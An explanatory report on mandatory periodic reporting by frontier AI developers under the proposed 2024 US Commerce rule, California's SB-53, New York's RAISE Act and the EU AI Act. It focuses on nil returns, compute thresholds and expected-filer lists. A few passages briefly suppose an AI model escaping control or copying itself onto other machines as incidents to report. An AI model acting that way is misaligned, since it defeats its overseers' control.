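# Mandatory periodic reporting of AI training and safety measures, including nil returns

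## What periodic reporting is and why nil returns matter

Mandatory periodic reporting is a legal duty on companies that build large AI models to tell a government authority, on fixed dates, what they are training, how they have assessed the dangers, or what has gone wrong. Some versions of the duty require a company to file even when it has nothing to report. This filing is called a nil return. Without it, an authority that receives no report from a developer for a quarter can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or failed to file.

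If a developer has to report only when it has done something the law covers, an authority can infer very little from its silence. The developer may have had nothing to report, missed the deadline, concluded (rightly or wrongly) that the duty fell on other companies, or had something to hide. If the law also required a nil return, which is a report stating that there is nothing to report, the authority would have either a statement it could test or a clear breach it could pursue.

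### Training runs, FLOP and internal use

An AI model of the kind these laws address contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. Computers adjust these weights as they work through text, images or other data, in a process called a training run. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition covers the long first stage, known as pre-training, and later rounds of tuning.

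Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. The total depends on factors including how many weights the model has, how much data it is trained on and how many times the run reuses that data (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A compute threshold is the number of FLOPs above which a legal duty begins, usually 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros).

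The same US proposal also covered computing clusters able in theory to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so an actual run would take longer. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. They also call training computation only a rough proxy for what a model can do. It appeals to lawmakers because a company can count it and an outsider may be able to verify the count.

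Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or after release, for instance to write code or run experiments. California's law on large AI developers, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), does not define the phrase, but its definition of "deploy" shows roughly where internal use stops. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, but it is not clearly internal use either.

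When a company announces a model's release, anyone can ask where the safety documents are. There is no such announcement when a company uses a model internally, so reports have to be due on fixed dates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, compares internal use with biosecurity, where rules govern laboratory research whether or not anything leaves the laboratory.

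### Three kinds of duty

Governments can ask for information on a schedule, after an event, or as a document that stays in public view. California's act does all three:

- A periodic report is due on fixed dates, whatever has happened. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own that it communicates in writing, a large frontier developer (one with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million) sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
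- An event-triggered report falls due only after a defined event. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to report it to Cal OES.
- A standing publication stays on display while the developer keeps it current. A large frontier developer posts a safety framework on its website, describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and reviews it at least once a year.

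Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a single portal for incident reports and periodic summaries, so the two may look much alike to the person filing, but their absence means different things. A month without incident reports is normal under an event-triggered duty, whereas a missing periodic report is an anomaly. This holds only if the authority knows a report was due and the law requires a filing even when there is nothing to report, which not all drafting does. A missing safety framework is also easy to notice, since anyone can look at the website, but a framework describes procedures and doesn't report what happened in the past quarter.

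### Nil returns, silence and expected filers

Silence here means filing nothing, whatever the reason. A nil return is a required filing in which the filer states that it had nothing to report for the period. The 2024 US proposal included one, called an "affirmation of no applicable activities", which a company would send by email.

A nil return is useful only if the authority notices when one is missing, so the authority needs a list of expected filers, the developers it knows the duty applies to. If a developer on the list does not file, the authority writes to it. The authority will not notice a missing return from a developer it does not know about.

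| What arrives | What the developer has asserted | What the authority can hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| Report filed | That the runs, assessments or incidents it describes were as described | The truth of each statement, and any duty to include everything relevant |
| Nil return filed | That nothing reportable happened in the period | The truth of that one statement, which a single reportable event disproves |
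| Nothing filed | Nothing | The failure to file, if the authority can show that a filing was due |

California's act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Failing to send a required document is a separate violation. In either case, a large frontier developer faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

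In California, a false nil return therefore carries no bigger fine than a missing one, and it is harder to punish. The Attorney General can penalise a developer for a missing return by showing that it was due and never arrived, but for a false one must prove that the statement was materially false and overcome any claim of an honest and reasonable mistake. However, a nil return gives the authority a statement by a named company about a definite period, which a document, an employee or a later accident can contradict.

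### Correctness and completeness

Once a filing arrives, the authority still has to judge whether it is correct, meaning that its statements are true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything it should.

Suppose a developer carried out three training runs above the threshold but reported only two, describing both accurately. Every statement in the filing would be true, but the filing would still mislead the authority about how many runs took place. If the developer instead listed all three but understated the computation used for one, the filing would be complete but incorrect. An inspector can check the description of a listed run against that run's logs, but has to search for an omitted run without any lead from the filing and without knowing whether such a run exists.

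In some rules, "incomplete" has a weaker sense. Under the US proposal, the Commerce Department would return an incomplete filing and require a new one within 14 days. That procedure deals with questions left blank but not with a training run the company never mentioned, because the form still looks complete.

In a nil return the two tests become one. The only statement in it is that nothing belonged in the report, so any omission makes the statement false. A developer that drops one run from a long report can protest that everything it wrote was accurate. A developer that drops the same run from a nil return has no such answer. (California's ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so the protest might not succeed there anyway, but it would at least give the lawyers something to argue about.)

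### The information gap

Governments came to want these reports because they were learning of advanced models at about the same time as the public. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the autumn of 2023 only the companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, including how they secured the models, and the US government typically heard of a new model after its public announcement. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since rescinded, aimed to inform the government earlier by requiring companies to report training that was under way or planned.

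The Commerce Department justified the resulting rule on national defence grounds because its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a statute on the readiness of American industry to supply defence needs. It wanted to know how many companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, how they tested their models and protected them from attack, and whether they had found dangerous capabilities, such as lowering the barrier to biological weapons. The department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies were above the proposed thresholds for models and clusters, which suggests it had much to learn. That is a strikingly wide range for an industry with so few companies at the top, and the department had already sent developers a mandatory survey that January. The survey answers were confidential, however, so the department may have kept the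 range wide partly out of discretion.

By 2025 the major AI developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so each company could choose what to include. The California Legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest argument that disclosure should be compulsory and that somebody should check it. They start with two industries that knew more than they told the public and regulators. Tobacco manufacturers had research confirming that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In their view, AI developers are in a similar position because they have the most complete information about their own models' capabilities and risks.

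Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure would not have been enough, because tobacco companies confused the public even where independent evidence was available. They therefore want independent verification of what companies claim, an approach they sum up as "trust but verify". They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about measures against them. Those scores cover only public disclosure in 2024, and a confidential filing to an authority could contain more or less information.

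The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because an AI developer may not know the dangers of its product. Tobacco companies had evidence of harm in their files, and a well-drafted reporting duty could have made them disclose it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks, which is one of their reasons for wanting outside evaluators. A company can report only what it has found out, so a correct and complete filing can still miss a danger nobody tested for.

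Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that reporting could assure a regulator that nobody was building an excessively risky system if the information were accurate and secure, and if governments paired reporting with something like external auditing. They also warn that a collection of such filings would be a prime target for spies. California exempts both the periodic summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. That reduces the danger of leaks, but it also keeps out journalists and researchers who might spot an error.

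Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act as foundational but limited, and questions whether a regime centred on disclosure is adequate to catastrophic risk. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures that developers must publish and required them only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The lack of standards hurts completeness most, because it is hard to identify what a disclosure leaves out when the law does not specify what a full one contains.

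### What a report may cover

A report may cover training activity, safety measures or incidents, and in each case the authority has to check whether it is correct and complete.

A correct report on training activity gives the true size of each run, and a complete one includes every run above the threshold. Sastry and colleagues point out that large runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. A large undeclared run is therefore likely to leave traces outside the developer's own records, which helps the authority check reports.

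Safety measures leave fewer such traces. A correct report describes tests that staff actually ran and the results they got, and a complete one includes the tests that went badly. The evidence for both is mostly in company records and the memories of the people who did the work.

Incident reporting is correct and complete if it accurately describes every event that meets the legal definition. But someone inside the company first has to notice each event and decide that it qualifies. If nobody does, the developer sends nothing or a good-faith nil return, and the quarter looks ordinary to the authority.

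## Which developers must report

A developer must file these reports only if it is big enough. Lawmakers measure size mainly by training computation, and some add a revenue test. They must also decide when the duty begins, because a model takes months to train and may then stay inside the company for months more. A developer that falls below a size threshold, or whose duty has not yet begun, need not report, however risky its work.

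### The legal tests

The California Legislature created two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (one built on broad data for a wide range of tasks) using more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each model on release and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, the upper tier, must also produce the safety framework and the periodic summaries. The $500 million revenue test for the upper tier counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant is included even if its own revenue is below the threshold.

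New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two tiers. The law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York, wherever they are based, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Qualifying research at the state's accredited colleges and universities is exempt. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

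The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the EU AI Act presumes any general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

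| | 2024 US proposal | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or lower by designation |
| Training that counts | Pre-training and later tuning | Original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same as California | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before release |
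| Revenue | No test | No test for the basic duties; above $500 million for the rest | Same as California | No test |
| When a developer comes under the rule | When it conducts or plans such a run | When it starts training and intends to pass the threshold | Same as California, if the model has a link to New York | When the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will |

### When the duty starts

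The US proposal applied earliest, since a plan to train was enough. California's rule applies only once training begins, and it counts the computing power the developer has used or intends to use. A company that starts a run intending to stop at 9 x 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier developer, but it becomes one if it decides halfway through to continue past 10^26. Outsiders are unlikely to see evidence of that decision, because it is in the company's planning documents.

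Under California's wording, a frontier developer need only have begun training, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The periodic summaries concern internal use of frontier models, so on a literal reading, a company in the middle of its first such run could owe no summary until the run passes 10^26 operations, even if its staff already use early versions of the model. A court might read the two definitions together and reach a different answer.

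California requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, so a model that is never released outside the company does not trigger one. The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March therefore does not join the upper tier until the following January.

### Counting to 10^26

Engineers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

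training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

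Take a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, which is 400 billion, and 4 × 10^13 tokens, which is 40 trillion:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The run falls 4 per cent short of the threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York. If the developer then trains the model further, adding 10 per cent to the compute used, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. Any addition above roughly 4.2 per cent would have been enough.

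Additions of that size are realistic. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of pre-training computation in the usual case and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Adding 14 per cent would take the example over 10^26, though adding 1 per cent would not. Both figures are probably too low for current practice, because they predate the reasoning models that companies began to release in late 2024, which depend on much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

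Suppose a law requires a developer to state each quarter whether it has trained any model using more than 10^26 operations. If a model passes that threshold only when training after pre-training is included, a nil return is true or false depending on whether the law counts that later training. If it does count, a developer could file a true nil return one quarter and a false one the next without starting a new large run, because its staff kept tuning an old model and nobody kept a running total.

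Heim and Koessler would count only the computation used in pre-training. They argue that the research linking computation to performance measures pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. Developers also tune the same model many times, and other companies tune it after them, so a fresh count for every version would be a heavy burden. These are reasonable points about workload, but for nil returns, a rule that ignores later training gives a developer near the threshold an obvious way to stay under it, by shifting work from pre-training to later stages. California's rule prevents this but requires more bookkeeping.

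California's law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that developer has used or intends to use, and counts modifications that "the developer applies". This leaves a gap when unrelated companies train the same model. If one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and another adds the last 10 per cent, the finished model exceeds 10^26, but neither company seems to have used that much under this wording, so both could truthfully say they are not frontier developers.

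The EU counts the most kinds of computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. California's text does not mention it. There is also no standard way to measure the computation that counts. For the company in the example, two honest methods that differ by 5 per cent would give opposite answers about whether it must report. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little while the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, and they are right about companies far above the threshold.

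### The list of expected filers

Without a list of expected filers, Cal OES could receive summaries from four companies in a quarter and not know whether two more were due.

California's act does not require developers to register, so for now the state depends on companies to identify themselves. The California Legislature evidently saw the difficulty, because the act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

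New York went further with the State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act that bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and offices, its major owners and three contacts who can answer official inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

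The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies must register by 1 January 2027. A spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against those that don't. The law allows a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file or failing to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that puts a company in this tier. The fine alone will not deter these companies, but operating without a statement is also unlawful.

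The funding arrangement may also help keep the list complete. Registered companies pay pro rata shares of the office's running costs, so a missing competitor could raise everyone else's bill. This would give them a reason to tell the office about unregistered competitors, and they are well placed to know who is training large models.

The office can use the list to see which companies have not sent a summary, but only among those that filed a statement, and some companies that should have filed may not have. The list also leaves out frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although they must report critical safety incidents. A company that decides it is just below the 10^26 threshold sends nothing. The National Law Review advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, links to New York and any exceptions. For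 a company near the threshold, this would be the most useful document the office could ask for, but registration does not oblige an unregistered company to send it.

An authority might be able to fill the gaps from public estimates, such as those of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation behind notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, about eighteen models exceed the EU threshold and three exceed the American one.

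CSIS infers that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which seems doubtful. Anthropic has none of the three models that Epoch places above 10^26 operations, yet Infobae and The Paypers both name it as a company that must register in New York. Its Mythos model, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, caused enough concern in 2026 for the White House to consider government review before release. Either Mythos took less than 10^26 operations or Epoch had too little information to include it. The second explanation is at least as likely, because companies publish few details of their largest training runs. An authority that relied on the public count could therefore miss a leading developer.

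### Computation as a trigger

The case against computation thresholds is that they are meant to identify dangerous models but measure danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call computation a very crude proxy for risk. They explain that more computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and the last depends heavily on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

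A fixed computation threshold also becomes a less accurate proxy over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's threshold is fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in roughly twenty months, and tenfold is the gap between the EU and California thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, some of them unremarkable by then, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's to 10^26. But better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

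Later improvements make training computation an even less reliable proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, the model in the example would perform like one trained with nearly 2 × 10^27 operations. Yet the enhancements might add only 1 per cent to the operations counted, so even California's more inclusive rule, which counts that added computation, would miss most of the improvement.

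California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047. He warned in his veto message, which CSIS quotes, that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed an act that uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for most of its duties. The act demands much less of the companies it covers than S.B. 1047 would have, which makes a rough test easier to defend, but it does not address the smaller models he warned about.

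The argument for using computation is that a reporting duty needs a test that a company can apply early and easily. A developer can estimate computation before training begins from the model's design and the amount of data, and it has to do so anyway to book the chips. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend computation as a first filter to decide who must report and undergo closer examination. They would base the choice of safety measures mostly on tests of what a model can do.

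The case for basing the duty on computation is stronger for nil returns than for regulation in general. If the duty depended on dangerous capabilities, a developer that tested less would find less, and could honestly file a nil return because it had not looked. A developer knows roughly how much computation it has used even if it has tested nothing. However, Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the rescinded US order set up an independent technical means of checking the amount a developer reports.

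A computation threshold also spares small firms, since few can pay for that much computation. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using optimistic 2024 rental prices. But they note that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold will spare fewer small firms over time. Sparing them then depends more on the revenue test, which is a poor guide to resources in an industry where investors pay for much of the training. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and little revenue can afford a 10^26 run and still owe no periodic summaries in California.

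The first version of New York's law would have covered that start-up. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the text signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability, if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final text has neither test. CSIS suggests that lawmakers dropped the distillation clause because it would not have covered other techniques that could also produce small, powerful models.

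Much risky work therefore falls below the reporting thresholds or outside the definitions. Distilled models and models built with more efficient methods may match older frontier models with a fraction of the computation. A specialised model trained on narrow scientific data may not be a foundation model, so in California its size would be irrelevant. The thresholds also count only training, which leaves out the tools a company connects to a finished model and the computation used to run it. The EU can address some of these gaps by designating a model. California's legislature found in its act that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it would have to pass another law to address the gaps.

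## The proposed US quarterly report and its nil return

The United States came closest to requiring periodic reports nationwide in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required AI developers to report to it every quarter. The rule never took effect. It set out who would owe a nil return and for how long, but the lawyers who summarised it interpreted those provisions differently.

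### From executive order to proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 14110*, 2024) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that is good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

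An executive order can instruct government agencies, but the president needs a statute to demand information from private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. According to the Federal Register, the act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Earlier delegations had given this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also handles export controls. The Bureau proposed to use little of it, asking companies only for emails and written answers, without inspections or sworn testimony.

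The Bureau began with a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. But the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The proposed rule would have made reporting a continuing duty, and a company that had answered the survey completely would have had to report only additions and changes.

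### The quarterly cycle

The proposal defined two "applicable activities": conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. Anyone in the United States who did either, or planned to within six months, had to notify the Bureau by email on the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). Each notice covered plans for the following six months, so the 15 April notice had to include everything planned up to 15 October.

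These dates would normally have given the Bureau three to six months' warning of a planned run. A company planning to start training on 1 October would have listed the run in April and again in July. A run planned for 20 October, just outside the April window, would first have appeared in July. But the Bureau would have had this warning only if the company already had a plan when it reported. A company that decided on a run in late July and began it in August would first have reported it on 15 October, with training well under way. The rule also left "plans" undefined, so a company could have argued that a run still waiting for its budget was not yet a plan.

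The notice itself could be short, since it only had to identify the activities. Most of the information would have come from questions that the Bureau sent afterwards, which had to cover at least four topics:

- training and other work on dual-use models, under way or planned, including how the company protected the training process from physical and cyber attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
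- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response
- anything else that affected the models' safety and reliability or raised national security concerns.

The company had 30 calendar days to answer, and seven more for each round of clarification unless the Bureau granted an extension. The Bureau set itself no deadline for sending the questions. If it had taken three months to send them, the answers about one quarter could have arrived a month after the next quarter's notice.

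On red-team testing, the executive order asked only for the results of tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run none could truthfully have reported none. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, the order asked for results in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

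### Clusters

The cluster duty applied whether or not the owner trained any models, so it could have covered a company that only rented out computing power. The order had provisionally defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The Bureau kept the capacity figure, dropped the single-site condition and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, so a developer could not have escaped the duty just by splitting a cluster between two well-connected buildings.

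The proposed rule also followed the order loosely on computing clusters. The order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power, but the Bureau's four compulsory topics are about models and mention neither. The Bureau could still have asked, because the list was only a minimum. The order also covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the rule covered "coming into possession" of one. Under a literal reading, a company that had bought a large cluster the year before and was still running it had no applicable activity to report. The Bureau probably did not intend this, since its explanation of the rule refers to companies that possess clusters.

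### The affirmation of no applicable activities

Once a company had notified the Bureau of an applicable activity, the proposed rule required it to send a nil return, called an "affirmation of no applicable activities", on the quarterly date for each of the next seven quarters in which it had none to report. After seven consecutive affirmations it could stop until it again had something to report. Companies also had to report planned activities, so an affirmation would most naturally mean that the company had carried out no covered activity in the quarter and planned none for the next six months. The rule did not specify the affirmation's wording or who in the company should send it.

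Law firms disagreed about who had to submit an affirmation of no applicable activities. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) said that any covered person without such activities "may" submit one. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also used "may", but limited the affirmation to those who had already filed a notification. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) treated it as required for the seven quarters after a notification.

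Mayer Brown's reading was right, because the rule uses the word "must" and the duty starts only with an earlier notification. The definition of "covered U.S. person" also supports this reading, since it includes every American citizen. If every covered person without a very large training run had owed an affirmation, most of the population would have had to email the Commerce Department every quarter.

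The other disagreement was over what the seven quarters counted. According to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, the duty ended after seven reports with no new information. Under the rule itself, it ended after seven quarters with no applicable activity. A company halfway through a nine-month training run might have no new information since its last notice, but because it is still training, it owes a notification and its count stays at zero.

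The Bureau seems to have caused the confusion in the preamble, the explanation it published ahead of the rule's text. It wrote there that a company which no longer met the requirements could stop reporting after seven reports of no "additions, updates, or changes". Elsewhere in the preamble it wrote that covered persons with nothing to report would affirm this each quarter, but left out the condition about an earlier notification. If the rule had become final, its text, which is clearer, would have bound companies.

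Suppose the rule had taken effect as drafted, and a company finished its last large run in December 2025 with no plans for another. Its filings would have run as follows:

| Filing date | Quarter covered | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | October to December 2025 | Last notification |
| 15 April 2026 | January to March 2026 | First affirmation |
| 15 July 2026 | April to June 2026 | Second |
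| 15 October 2026 | July to September 2026 | Third |
| 15 January 2027 | October to December 2026 | Fourth |
| 15 April 2027 | January to March 2027 | Fifth |
| 15 July 2027 | April to June 2027 | Sixth |
| 15 October 2027 | July to September 2027 | Seventh and last |
| 15 January 2028 | October to December 2027 | Nothing due |

Any new notification would have restarted the count. If the company had reported a planned run on 15 January 2027 and abandoned it in February, it would have had to file seven more affirmations, the last on 15 October 2028.

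### What the Bureau would have learned

Besides getting early warning, the Bureau could have compared each company's filings over time. If a company had listed a planned run in April and left it out in July, an official could have asked whether it had cancelled the run, delayed it or cut it to just below the threshold. The comparison would also have shown whether the weights had changed hands, and whether a company had stopped running a test that an earlier model did badly on.

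The design would have missed any company that never filed a first notification, because that company would have owed no affirmations and the Bureau would have had no missing return to notice. The 2024 survey could have helped, because the Bureau knew which companies it had surveyed and, according to the preamble, expected them to file every quarter. But the rule's text ties the affirmation to a notification and nowhere treats a survey answer as one. A company that answered the survey in early 2024 and then started nothing large might have owed no filing. A sentence requiring every surveyed company to file at least one return would have closed this gap for those companies.

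### Cost and objections

The Bureau estimated that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If the rule covered 15 companies, the Bureau's highest estimate, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. If it covered five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. The Bureau didn't show how it reached the total, which may be low given how much its questions could cover, but even several times as many hours would be a small expense for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run. The Bureau expected the number of covered companies to grow unless it raised the thresholds.

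The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024, particularly on how often companies should file and how it should collect and store their answers. An agency normally replies to comments when it issues the final rule, but the Bureau issued none, so the replies below come from the reasons it gave with the proposal.

The Bureau argued that quarterly filing gave the government timely information and that fixed dates let companies plan the work. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told the Bureau that a quarterly snapshot was a good first step but of limited use without context. It wanted each report to include an up-to-date overview of the company's safety and security practices and its earlier applicable activities. It also wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovery.

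That answers the complaint that quarterly filing is too frequent, but it is a much weaker answer to the institute's complaint that quarterly filing is too slow. A company might have answered the spring questions on 15 May and discovered the next day that its model could copy itself onto other machines. It would not have had to notify the Bureau again until 15 July, and its next answers would have been due in mid-August at the earliest. Monthly filing would have shortened the delay but multiplied the paperwork, most of it in months when nothing had happened. The institute's event-triggered one-week deadline would have been a better remedy. The institute's request for an overview added less, since the Bureau's questions already had to cover much of the same information.

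The worry about secrecy was that the Bureau would hold several companies' training plans and security arrangements in one place. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive". Its main reassurance was that the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. That restricts officials but doesn't prevent theft by a foreign intelligence service. The Bureau was also still asking for advice on storage while proposing that companies email their six-month plans.

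The legal objection is that Congress passed the act to secure defence supplies, which a quarterly report on the safety of commercial chatbots does not do. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes in its analysis of the act that the president's powers depend on how "national defense" is defined. The statutory definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity".

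The Bureau argued that because makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, the government needs to know who is building better ones and whether these are reliable and secure enough for military equipment. It also argued that foreign adversaries might turn such models into weapons, and that the red-team results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter them.

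The earlier steps fit a study of industrial capacity well, but the last is strained because it justifies questions about misuse by pointing to investment that might follow. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it made the argument harder to defend by describing the information as vital to ensuring that the technology met stringent standards for safety and reliability. That sounds more like safety regulation than a survey of suppliers. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide whether the argument held.

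### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Work on the proposed rule, which was based on the order, then stopped. Two months earlier, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, had listed the rule as not finalised. It is unclear whether the Bureau formally withdrew the proposal, but this matters little in practice because a proposed rule is not binding. A statute would have been harder to undo. The Biden administration had been looking at legislation in Congress when the survey went out, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

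Federal policy since then has been mostly voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The review is tied to a model's release, so it would not produce a filing in a quarter when a company released nothing.

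It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework behind it. The public doesn't know whether the framework calls for regular updates from developers.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. They promised internal controls and outside audits. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have since promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept to the accord. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary, so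 a company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law.

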